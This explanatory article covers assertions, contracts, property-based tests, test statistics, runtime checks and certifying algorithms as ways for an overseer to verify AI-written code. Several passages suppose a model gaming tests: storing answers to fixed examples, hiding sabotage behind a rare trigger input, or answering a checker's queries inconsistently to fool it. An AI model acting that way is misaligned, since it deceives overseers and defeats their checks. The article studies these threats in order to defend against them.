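# Assertions, Contracts and Property-Based Tests as Checks on AI Output

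## What are assertions, contracts and property-based tests?

Programmers use assertions, contracts and property-based tests to specify what a program must do in a form that a computer can check. The programmer writes a general rule, such as "the output is always in order", rather than the expected output for a particular input, and a tool runs the program and checks for violations. These checks have been in use for decades. They matter for AI because an overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept a model's output, needs better evidence than reading the code provides.

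*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that AI writes code faster than people can review it, and that this code is plausible but not necessarily correct. It looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. One response is to automate the review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a code review model at OpenAI that reads every change staff propose to the company's code. This deals with the volume, but the reviewer is part of the same model that writes code, so the overseer still has to trust a model's judgment.

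The other common response is to run the program on a few inputs. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare described how a programmer finds a reasonably wide variety of cases on which the program works and then "believes that it will always work". A few passing cases are very weak evidence that the program works on other inputs, and even weaker evidence if the model saw those cases while writing the code.

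The hope of doing better rests on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Where checking is much easier, an overseer can judge work it could not have done. At Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which anyone can verify. Programs are harder to check than single outputs. One quick scan shows whether a sorted list is in order, but no scan can show that a sorting program is right about every possible list. Assertions and properties instead check the output of a single run, and the check is repeated on other inputs.

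### One faulty function and several checks

Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one element, the pivot, moving smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorting each side the same way. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents write property-based tests, illustrate the method with a version that contains a mistake:

```python
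def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]
    return qsort(smaller) + [p] + qsort(larger)
```

An element equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger, so it goes to neither side and disappears.

An example test checks one fixed input against one expected output. Given `[3, 1, 2]`, this function returns `[1, 2, 3]`, and the test passes. A test with any other list without repeats would pass too. Someone making up test lists by hand could easily write ten without repeating a number within any of them.

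A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. The obvious property to test for a sort, that the output is in order, would not expose this fault however many lists a tool tried. The faulty function always returns an ordered list, because at every level of the recursion everything to the left of the pivot is smaller and everything to the right is larger. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about a sort that drops elements. In its terms, the oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable, is only partial.

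The property for a sorting function has to be that the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input, with each element appearing as many times as before. Requiring an ordered output with "the same elements as the input" may not be enough, as Keles shows in *Introduction to Property Based Testing*. If "same elements" only means that whatever occurs in one list also occurs in the other, a function that turns `[2, 2, 1, 3, 4]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4]` still passes. The faulty quicksort fails the permutation property on any list with a repeated element, because equal elements stay in the same partition until one becomes the pivot and the others are dropped. For integers, the property fully determines the output, since exactly one list is both in order and a permutation of the input.

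Few properties specify a function's behavior that precisely. Course notes from the University of Toronto describe the usual trade-off, in which the tester can run the code on far more inputs but has a looser definition of what counts as correct.

All of these statements share one form, which Naziri and colleagues write out in symbols. For a program f:

for all x: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

Here x is an input and pre(x) is the condition x must meet to be valid. P is the property, which may refer to the input as well as the output, as the permutation check must. For the quicksort, every list of integers satisfies pre(x). For a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, pre(x) requires that the list already be in order.

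### Conditions written into the program

An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches it. In Python, the programmer writes `assert` followed by the condition, and the program raises an error if the condition is false. A precondition is an assertion about a function's input that must hold before the call. A postcondition is an assertion about the output when the function returns, and it usually relates the output to the input.

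These ideas began as tools for reasoning on paper. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces them to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Turing's motive was similar to the overseer's. According to Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, he saw a need to separate the tester from the developer and suggested that they communicate through assertions, which the developer writes and the tester checks. Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes, though Q may never finish.

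Loops need an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after each round, because nobody can write a separate condition for each of an unknown number of rounds. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 at each step. Hoare's rule for loops is that if one round preserves the invariant, any number of rounds will. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and the condition for continuing is false, so 17 = 2 + 5 × 3 and 2 is less than 5, which means the division is correct.

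Data structures have invariants too. For example, in a binary tree, the parent of a node's left child should be that node. In *Applying “Design by Contract”*, Meyer (1992) requires such a condition to hold after the program creates an object and after every public operation on it, but allows an operation to break it temporarily.

Meyer's larger contribution was to treat preconditions, postconditions and invariants together as a contract between a function and the code that calls it. He compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. Similarly, a function that adds a child to a tree node might have the precondition that the new node exists, and the postcondition that the new node's parent is the current node and the count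 of children has gone up by one. A failed check shows where the bug is, since the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition and the function for meeting the postcondition.

Hoare wanted to prove his assertions. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, could evaluate assertions while the program ran, and the developer chose how many to switch on. Evaluating an assertion is far less work than proving it, but it covers only the inputs the program actually receives.

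A contract can also specify what an ambiguous request means. Lahiri gives the example of applying the instruction "remove duplicates" to the list `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. A language model will typically write code for the first reading. If the user meant the second, a postcondition stating that each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input will fail when that code runs on a list with a repeat.

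### Generating the inputs

A postcondition catches nothing until someone supplies an input that breaks it. A property-based test supplies the inputs as well. It pairs a property with an input generator, which is code that produces random inputs, and runs the two together many times in search of a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. For the quicksort, a test in the Python library Hypothesis takes a few lines:

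```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_qsort(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # ordered
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)               # permutation
```

The line that starts with `@given` names the generator, which here produces lists of integers of any length. By default, Hypothesis runs the test on 100 random inputs, according to its guide. Code that passes on all of them may still have a bug.

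When an input fails, the tool shrinks it by trying smaller and simpler variants and keeping the ones that still fail. A failing list such as `[7, -31, 7, 204]` might lose its two irrelevant elements and then have both 7s lowered to zero. Hypothesis' *Testing performance optimizations* includes a merge sort with the same defect, for which the tool reported the input `[0, 0]`, where the function had returned `[0]`. An overseer who has never read the code can see from this example that the function drops duplicates.

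Property-based testing dates from *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a Haskell module of about 300 lines. Claessen and Hughes described it as a combination of "two relatively old ideas", specifications as oracles and random testing. Shrinking came from a user, Andy Gill, who found the original counterexamples too large to understand. Most widely used languages now have a descendant of QuickCheck. In *Properties for the People*, Pierce (2026) reports that one of these, Hypothesis, is downloaded over four million times a week. He also argues that properties are a good way to tell AI agents what to build, because they are precise and a machine can run them.

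Preconditions complicate the generator. Claessen and Hughes tested the property that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, and in one run it reached its limit of 1,000 candidates with only 64 valid tests. Most of the lists it kept were also trivial, since a list with fewer than two elements is always ordered. In a run that completed 100 tests, only 19 used a list with more than one element. Claessen and Hughes therefore wrote a custom generator that builds ordered lists directly.

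A test can fail on correct code if the generated input or the property is wrong. In the guide to Hypothesis, a correct selection sort fails on `[1.0, nan, 0]` because `nan`, the computer's marker for "not a number", has no place in any ordering. The fix is to stop generating `nan`. Claessen and Hughes give an example of a wrong property. Reversing two joined lists should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. They deliberately wrote the two in the wrong order, and the property failed on QuickCheck's first try, although the reversing function was correct.

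### Kinds of property

Most properties that people write belong to a handful of kinds.

- A condition on a single output: a sort returns an ordered permutation of its input.
- A round trip: decoding an encoded message gives back the message.
- A comparison with a second implementation: a fast merge sort and a slow bubble sort return the same list.
- A relation between two runs, which testers call metamorphic: in a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a.
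- The absence of a crash: a compiler does not crash on any syntactically valid program.

Metamorphic properties are for cases where nobody can say what the right output is. To confirm directly that a route is the shortest, a tester might have to list every possible route, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues note in *Metamorphic Testing* (2018) that the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. The tester can instead swap the start and end points and check that the program returns a route of the same length, which takes one extra run. However, a program that is wrong by the same amount in both directions will still pass.

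Round trips have a similar weakness. Reversing a list twice should return the original, but a function that returns the list unchanged also passes that test. Claessen and Hughes point out that two other laws together identify list reversal uniquely: a one-element list is its own reverse, and the reverse of two joined lists is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. Crash checks take the least effort because they don't require a statement of what the program should do, but they miss every wrong answer that the program returns without crashing.

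At the trading firm Jane Street, as Pierce reports, a study of developers found that they mostly stick to a few of these patterns, chiefly comparisons with another implementation, validity conditions and round trips. Which pattern a tester picks can decide whether the bug turns up at all. The faulty quicksort gets through several perfectly reasonable properties:

| Property | Result for the faulty quicksort |
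|---|---|
| The output is in order | Passes on every list |
| Sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once | Passes on every list |
| Reversing the input does not change the output | Passes on every list |
| The output matches Python's built-in sort | Fails on any list with a repeat |
| The output is an ordered permutation of the input | Fails on any list with a repeat |
| Joining a list to itself doubles the length of the output | Fails on every list except the empty one |

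The last property in the table and the one about reversing the input are both metamorphic. Doubling the list creates the repeated numbers that trigger the bug, so even a generator that never produced a repeat would expose the bug, with `[0]` as the counterexample.

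## How much does passing a randomized test establish?

A randomized test can miss a bug by luck, and simple arithmetic gives the odds. Suppose each random input triggers the bug with probability p. One input misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If one input in a thousand triggers the bug, 100 inputs all miss it with probability 0.999^100, which is about 90%.

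An overseer has the reverse problem. The test has passed n times, and the overseer wants to know how large p could still be. Medical researchers ask the same question when nobody in a small trial has a bad reaction. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, look for the p at which n clean results in a row would be an unlikely fluke. If the fluke should have a probability of 5%, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

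p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n passes with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 100 passes, the number Hypothesis runs by default, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 passes.

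| Passes in a row | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 bug | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically zero | 5% |

The 95% means that if p were 3% or more, 100 passes in a row would happen no more than about 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the code is correct, which also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. Suppose the overseer gave even odds that a function was either perfect or had a bug that made it fail on one input in a thousand. After 100 passes, the overseer should still put the chance of the bug at 47.5%. After 10,000 passes, it would be about 0.005%.

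The limit covers all bugs combined, since p can be the chance that an input breaks the property for any reason. It does not cover failures that don't break the property. The faulty quicksort would pass a million tests that check only order, and the resulting limit of three in a million would be true but useless for judging whether the program sorts correctly.

Most bugs that random tests find have a high p. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran property-based tests on mutants, which are deliberately altered programs, and varied the number of inputs. Of the mutants they caught, the tests caught 76% within the first 20 inputs. That figure excludes the mutants that no test caught, which is where the rare bugs would be. The Hypothesis documentation warns that the default settings may miss uncommon bugs, and mentions new bugs in SymPy, an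 algebra library, that appeared only after several million inputs.

### p depends on the generator

The probability p is the total probability that the generator assigns to failing inputs, so it depends on both the generator and the bug.

The faulty quicksort drops repeated elements, so only lists with a repeat trigger the bug. Suppose a test uses lists of five integers. If the generator draws each integer evenly from a million values, each of the ten pairs in a list matches with probability one in a million, so about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat. A test with 100 lists then has a 0.1% chance of catching the bug. If the generator draws from only ten values, 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 of the 100,000 possible lists have no repeat, so about 70% of lists trigger the bug. The chance that 100 lists all miss it is about 1 in 10^52.

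Both tests use the same function and property, but to have a 95% chance of catching the bug, the overseer needs about 300,000 lists from the wide range and only three from the narrow one. Extra draws help only in proportion to their number, so improving the generator first is usually better.

A generator that can produce every valid input may still be a poor one. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, give the example of a generator that builds a number by tossing a coin, adding 1 for each heads and stopping at the first tails. Every natural number is possible, but half the draws are 0, and a number above 30 comes up about once in two billion draws. They report that Palamedes, a tool that writes generators automatically, produces a generator skewed in this way.

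Filtering also skews the inputs, more severely for trees than for QuickCheck's ordered lists. In *Designing Effective Property-Based Testing Frameworks*, Keles (2026) generated 200,000 random binary trees and counted the valid search trees, in which each node is larger than everything to its left and smaller than everything to its right. About 63,000 were valid, but 97% of those were empty or had a single node, and none had more than five. So if a program passed 100 tests on trees filtered this way, about three of those tests would have used a tree with two or more nodes.

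This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because many bugs show up on tiny inputs. Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in their paper on *Etna*, a platform for comparing testing methods, that generating trees and filtering them can find every bug in a standard tutorial's set of faulty search trees. The approach works less well for red-black trees, which must also satisfy rules about balance and color. They call it hopeless for generating C programs free of undefined behavior.

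### Whoever writes the generator decides what gets tested

In Hypothesis, adding `unique=True` to the list generator rules out repeats. The chance p that a generated input exposes the quicksort bug would then be zero, and the test would pass however long it ran. Someone who read only the property would miss this, because the property is the strongest there is for sorting. The filter wouldn't look suspicious either, since excluding `nan` from a sorting test is a similar change and is legitimate. An overseer has to check whether the program's users could supply each kind of excluded input.

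AI agents make this mistake often enough to matter. Of the failures of property-based tests that Jing and colleagues sampled, 31% came from filters that removed the triggering inputs and another 31% from a wrong range of values. Some agents' instructions also encourage it. Agentic-PBT, an agent that Naziri and colleagues studied, is prompted to miss some valid inputs rather than draw invalid ones when it cannot avoid both. That makes sense for a bug hunter who doesn't want to send maintainers false alarms. It is wrong for an overseer, who will notice a false alarm and can dismiss it, but has no sign that a valid input is missing.

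A generator may be unable to produce some inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app that fails only on a system event such as a low battery. If the testing tool cannot produce system events, passing tests provide no evidence about that failure, however many are run.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. Peculiar inputs are good for provoking failures, but only inputs that mimic typical use can support a claim about how the program will perform from day to day. The 3/n limit therefore applies to failures in use only if the generator draws inputs as users would supply them. Realistic inputs may never reach a rare catastrophic failure, which, as Hamlet and Taylor point out, calls for tests aimed at it. An overseer can use a hundred realistic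 inputs to support the 3% limit and direct the strange ones wherever a failure would be worst.

### Ways to reach rarer bugs

The simplest remedy is to give extra weight to values where programs often go wrong, such as zero, the empty list, the largest allowed number and repeated elements. This takes almost no extra effort and would expose the quicksort bug quickly, but it only helps with bugs at boundaries that the tool's designer thought of. For example, a program might fail when a list reaches 4,097 elements because of an internal buffer, and no general-purpose tool would give that length extra weight.

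Custom generators matter most when parts of the input depend on each other, because Hypothesis' built-in generators draw each value separately. Naziri and colleagues describe a function that averages data over groups of devices, where every device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups rarely satisfies this requirement. The agent's generator instead drew a group label for each device and then grouped the devices by label, so every draw was valid.

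Generators for complicated inputs take a lot of work to write. Ng and colleagues report that the team behind Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, took about six months to write a working generator of roughly 5,400 lines, and has had to keep changing it. AI has reduced that work. Ng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.0 to restate Cedar's validity rules in a form from which another tool derived a generator in under a minute. For Strata, a language used in program verification, they had the same model write the generators, and the testing effort found 37 bugs.

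Even a good author faces some obstacles. Ng and colleagues cite a result by Yu and colleagues that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some preconditions have no efficient generator. For these, a tester must either draw inputs and discard those that fail the precondition, or settle for a smaller set of inputs. Even when a generator can produce every valid input, someone has to choose how often it takes each option. In *Tuning Random Generators*, Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe setting these weights by hand as tedious, because it is hard to see how one weight affects the overall distribution. Their method adjusts the weights automatically toward an objective that someone still has to choose.

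Coverage-guided generation steers the search by recording which branches of the code each input runs. The tool keeps inputs that reach new branches and makes small changes to them to try to reach more. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) explains how to combine this with a generator. The generator makes its random choices by reading a string of bytes, and the tool changes those bytes, so the result is still a valid input. But changing an early byte can change a choice that everything later depends on, so the new input may have little in common with the one the tool kept.

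Coverage guidance seems to add little to a good generator. Ng and colleagues point to a study by Vikram and Padhye in which it added only marginally to the branches that a strong generator already reached. A test can also reach a branch without finding the bug in it. For the faulty quicksort, the list `[2, 1, 3]` already makes both comparisons come out true once and false once. A repeated element makes both come out false, which is a new combination but not a new branch, so a tool guided only by branch coverage would not keep that input.

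Stateful generation produces a sequence of operations. To test a search tree, the tool starts with an empty tree and inserts random keys. To test a database, as Keles describes, it creates tables, adds rows and deletes them, with each step depending on the state left by earlier steps. This finds bugs that appear only after a particular sequence of operations, and it avoids having to generate a whole valid database at once. Its weakness is that the operations under test also build the inputs. If a faulty insertion never produces a deep tree, the test never runs the deletion code on one.

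### Reporting the distribution

An overseer can check the generator by having the test print the inputs it drew. For the quicksort, printing the share of lists that contained a repeat would distinguish the two generators. But the overseer has to know which feature to check, and anyone who had thought of repeats could have written a test for them.

Sampling the generator is also a weak way to check that it produces rare features, since finding one may take as many draws as testing the program itself. Ng and colleagues' library, Basalt, lets developers prove facts about the distribution using the same generator code that runs in the test. For one Cedar generator, they proved that at least 27% of the rule sets would contain more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, provided the settings allow such rule sets. The chance that 100 independent draws all lack that feature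 is then at most 0.73^100, or about 1 in 50 trillion. The test will therefore almost certainly exercise the feature, though a bug may also require something rarer.

### When the draws are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that each input is drawn independently from the same distribution. Real tools depart from this in several ways, some of which help. Hypothesis, for example, tries not to repeat inputs, so a test on integers from 0 to 19 stops after 20 runs, having covered every possible input. Passing that test establishes much more than a 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

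Hypothesis also replaces inputs that a filter rejects and does not count the rejected ones toward the 100. If a test accepts only even numbers, the tool draws roughly 200 integers to get 100 tests, and the 3% limit then applies only to even numbers. Hypothesis treats inputs above an internal size limit the same way, so a bug that appears only on very large inputs can have a p of zero even if nobody wrote a filter.

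Repeated runs add up only if they use new inputs. A company that runs a 100-input test every night on unchanged code will have tried about 30,000 inputs after 300 nights, enough for a limit of one in ten thousand on the failure rate. Hypothesis has a setting, `derandomize`, described in *Configuring test settings*, that makes the test deterministic. With it on, the company would have tried the same 100 inputs 300 times.

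The overseer needs a record of every test run, including the failures, because a faulty program can eventually pass if the test is repeated. A program that fails on 3% of random inputs passes a 100-input test about 5% of the time, so someone who runs the test 20 times has about a 62% chance of getting at least one pass to show.

The arithmetic is different for stateful and coverage-guided tests. In a stateful test, each sequence counts as one draw, so 100 independent sequences of 50 operations are 100 draws, not 5,000. In a coverage-guided test, each input depends on the results of earlier ones. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reveal something new, such as a path through the program that no earlier input took. In its example, that chance was about 1 in 50 million after 100 hours. If every undiscovered bug lies on a new path, the chance that the next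 input will find a bug is no higher. According to *Assurances in Software Testing*, such an estimate applies only to the tool that produced the inputs.

### Fixed examples and fresh inputs

A program can pass any set of fixed examples by storing the answers. If a model has seen that `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`, it can write a line that returns exactly that, and ten such lines pass ten example tests without any sorting. On fresh random lists, a program that stores ten answers fails nearly every time, so the first few draws expose it. Adding a special case for each counterexample doesn't help much, because the next run draws different lists. A program must be right on about 97% of the generator's inputs to have even a 5% chance of passing 100 fresh ones.

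This protection depends on the model not knowing the inputs in advance, so the overseer should choose the random seed after the model has handed over the code and leave `derandomize` off. Fresh inputs are a strong defense against shortcuts that make a program wrong on many inputs, but they offer almost no defense against a saboteur who chose where to hide the fault. If code misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, and the generator draws evenly, p is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Ruling out such a fault by the rule of three would take about 1,750 years at a billion tests per second. A check can defend against this kind of sabotage if it uses randomness to examine each output rather than to choose the inputs.

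## When can every output be checked as it is produced?

Random tests will almost never find a fault that only one particular 64-bit number triggers. But if a function only computes an answer, the fault does no harm until someone supplies that number and the function returns a wrong result. An overseer can catch that result before anyone uses it by checking the postcondition on every real call, provided the wrong result violates the postcondition. This runtime checking doesn't require generating test inputs or guessing which inputs users will supply, because it checks each output as the function produces it.

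For the faulty quicksort, the overseer could write a wrapper that returns the output only if it passes:

```python
def safe_sort(xs):
    before = list(xs)        # private copy of the input
    ys = qsort(xs)
    ordered = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    if ordered and Counter(ys) == Counter(before):
        return ys
    return sorted(before)    # fallback
```

Given `[2, 2, 1]`, a faulty quicksort returns `[1, 2]`. A wrapper detects that the input and output counts differ and calls Python's built-in sort instead. Lahiri notes that runtime checks give stronger coverage than testing before release but slow the program down.

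### Costs and fallbacks

The slowdown depends on the algorithm the check uses. Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates counts how often each number in the result occurs in the input. Each count scans the whole input, so with 100,000 different numbers the check makes 10 billion comparisons, while the function needs a single pass. Counting all the numbers once and looking up the totals would make the check about as fast as the function.

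A postcondition that relates the output to the input also needs the input as it was before the call. An in-place sorting function overwrites its input, so `safe_sort` first copies the list. Without the copy, the check would compare the altered list with itself, and a function that replaced every element with zero would pass.

Copying the input can take far longer than running the function. Binary search repeatedly halves the range it is searching, so it finds a number in an ordered list of a million entries in about 20 steps. Copying that list takes a million. For such cases, *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends preventing or monitoring changes to the input. Checking the precondition that the list is in order would also take about a million steps, so someone has to establish it separately, perhaps when the program builds the list.

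A failed check shows that something is wrong but does not supply the right answer. `safe_sort` can fall back on a sort that the overseer already trusts, but the new code is needed only if it is sometimes better than that sort. The fallback is usually slower, does less, or is a person. The check must also run before the output takes effect, which is harder when an AI agent's output is an action such as sending an email. The wrapper needs a time limit too, because a postcondition is never checked if the function never returns.

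A program can correct its own answers to some arithmetic problems. Suppose an addition program is right on most pairs of numbers but wrong on x and y. McConnell and colleagues describe a method that picks a random number r, has the program compute x + r and y − r, and then has it add the two results. The r cancels out, so the correct total is still x + y, but the program may never have to add x and y directly. *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, by Wasserman and Blum, argues for building such self-correctors into software alongside the checks.

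### Answers that come with evidence

McConnell and colleagues show that checking a bare answer from a finite set takes as much work as computing it. For example, a program might decide whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. An overseer with a fast, reliable check for a bare "yes" or "no" could try it on both answers and see which one passed, without running the program. To make checking easier, the program has to return more than the answer.

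A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, led two of its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, to decide that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. In 1991 the library gained a program that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent the developers a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code was not, and they took some days to find the mistake.

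A certifying algorithm does this by returning a witness with each output, which is evidence that a simple checker can use to prove the output correct. For example, a program asked for the greatest common divisor of 30 and 18 returns 6, with the numbers −1 and 2 as the witness. The checker confirms three facts:

- 6 divides 30.
- 6 divides 18.
- 30 × (−1) + 18 × 2 = 6.

The two divisions show that 6 is a common divisor, but 3 would pass them too. The equation rules out any larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 30 and 18 also divides 30 × (−1) + 18 × 2, which is 6. The equation alone would not be enough, since 30 × (−2) + 18 × 4 = 12, and 12 does not divide 30.

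Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor also yields the witness if its steps are recorded. Dividing 30 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly. Working backwards, 6 = 18 − 12 and 12 = 30 − 18, so 6 = 2 × 18 − 30. The overseer doesn't need to know any of this, or why such a witness always exists, because the three facts prove the answer wherever the witness came from.

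Checkers can be much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, the program that pairs up as many nodes of a network as possible has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The drawing program has 900 lines, and its checkers total 130.

### Questioning the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan took a different approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They were mainly concerned with ordinary programs, which return no witness, and they let the checker run the program on other inputs as well. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's definition of a program checker. For a program P, an input x and a number k that sets the level of confidence:

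- If P is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If program P is right on input x but wrong elsewhere, the definition allows the checker to give either verdict. A checker could meet the definition by running a second program known to be correct, but then P would be unnecessary. Kompella and Adleman therefore require the checker to do much less work than any program that solves the problem, not counting the checker's calls to P.

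One example is finding the remainder when a^b is divided by m, a calculation used in RSA encryption. Since a^b × a^f = a^(b+f), the checker picks a random f and calls P, the program being checked, for all three powers. Suppose P returns 5 as the remainder of 3^4 on division by 7, when the right answer is 4. With f = 2, P correctly returns 2 for 3^2 and 1 for 3^6. But 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3, not 1, so the check fails. The method depends on P being right for most exponents, which the checker has to test first with further calls. Calls to P account for most of the computation, because each one is a full run of the program.

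The definition also assumes that P is a fixed program whose answer to one question does not depend on the others. This is reasonable for code that keeps no memory between calls, but it may not hold for a language model that answers the checker's questions directly. After giving 5 for 3^4, the model could give 3 for 3^6, and the equation would hold.

### Freivalds's test

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized check that needs no output from the program beyond its original answer. It tests whether two matrices (grids of numbers) multiply to give a third. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while multiplying a matrix by a vector (a single column of numbers) takes only n². To test whether AB = C, the checker draws a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes three matrix–vector products.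 If AB = C, the two results are always equal.

Here C has one wrong entry, 51 instead of 50:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    AB = [19 22]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]        [43 51]
```

There are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the error:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
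| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

One trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. When the checker computes row i of Dr, it adds that entry if the jth entry of r is 1 and leaves it out if it is 0. The two possible totals differ whatever the rest of r contains, so at most one of them can be zero. The probability that k independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 2^−k. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and miss an error less than once in a million times.

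This bound resembles the (1 − p)^n of random testing, where p was unknown and a saboteur could make it tiny. The 1/2 here, however, comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound holds for any matrices and any wrong C, including one designed to deceive.

However, whoever produces C must not be able to predict r. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before the checker draws its vectors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, draws a fresh vector for each round.

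Casting out nines, a much older check that al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, shows the weakness of a predictable test. It checks a multiplication by comparing repeated digit sums. For 12 × 13, the factors have digit sums 3 and 4, which multiply to 12, and 12 has digit sum 3. The correct product, 156, also reduces to 3, but so does 165. Repeating the check will never expose this error, because the method compares remainders after division by 9, and 156 and 165 differ by 9. McConnell and colleagues prove that replacing 9 with a prime drawn at random from a large enough range catches any wrong product with high probability.

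Freivalds's bound also requires exact arithmetic. Rounding can make the two sides of the check differ slightly even when the product is right, so the checker has to tolerate small differences and may miss a small error. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), on verifying language models' computations, uses a version with rounded numbers only as a diagnostic.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the test also saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector, because the check takes as much work as the calculation. But many programs use the same matrix A repeatedly. Wasserman and Blum suggest generating and processing random bits before the program runs. A checker could draw a secret r in advance and multiply it by A once. Each later check would take about 2n multiplications instead of n².

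### Which tasks have a cheap check

For many tasks, either the answer is easy to check as it stands or a short witness makes it so.

| Task | Witness | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The original position of each output element | Confirms the order and that each position appears once |
| Factoring | None beyond the factors | Multiplies them and tests that each is prime |
| Satisfying constraints | None beyond the solution | Tests each constraint |
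| Shortest routes from one place | The distance to every other place | Examines each road |
| Optimizing under linear constraints | A weight for each constraint | Adds up the weighted constraints |

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* points out that checking that a sorting program's output is a permutation of its input is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program helps. If the program turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, it can also return the numbers' original positions, 2, 3 and 1. In one pass, the checker looks up each position in the original list, confirms that the number there matches the output, and rejects any repeated position.

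A checker can verify shortest routes directly, without relying on the metamorphic test of swapping the two ends. The program returns its claimed distance from the start to every place (mathematicians call these numbers potentials). The checker confirms that the start has distance 0 and that no road gives a shorter distance to any place than the one claimed. It also confirms that every other distance equals the claimed distance to some place plus the length of a road from there. Suppose the start is S, and one-way roads run from S to A (length 2), from A to B (length 1) and from S to B (length 5). The correct distance to B is 3. If the program returns 5, the check fails because the road from A gives a shorter distance. If it returns 2, the check fails because the roads into B give only 3 and 5.

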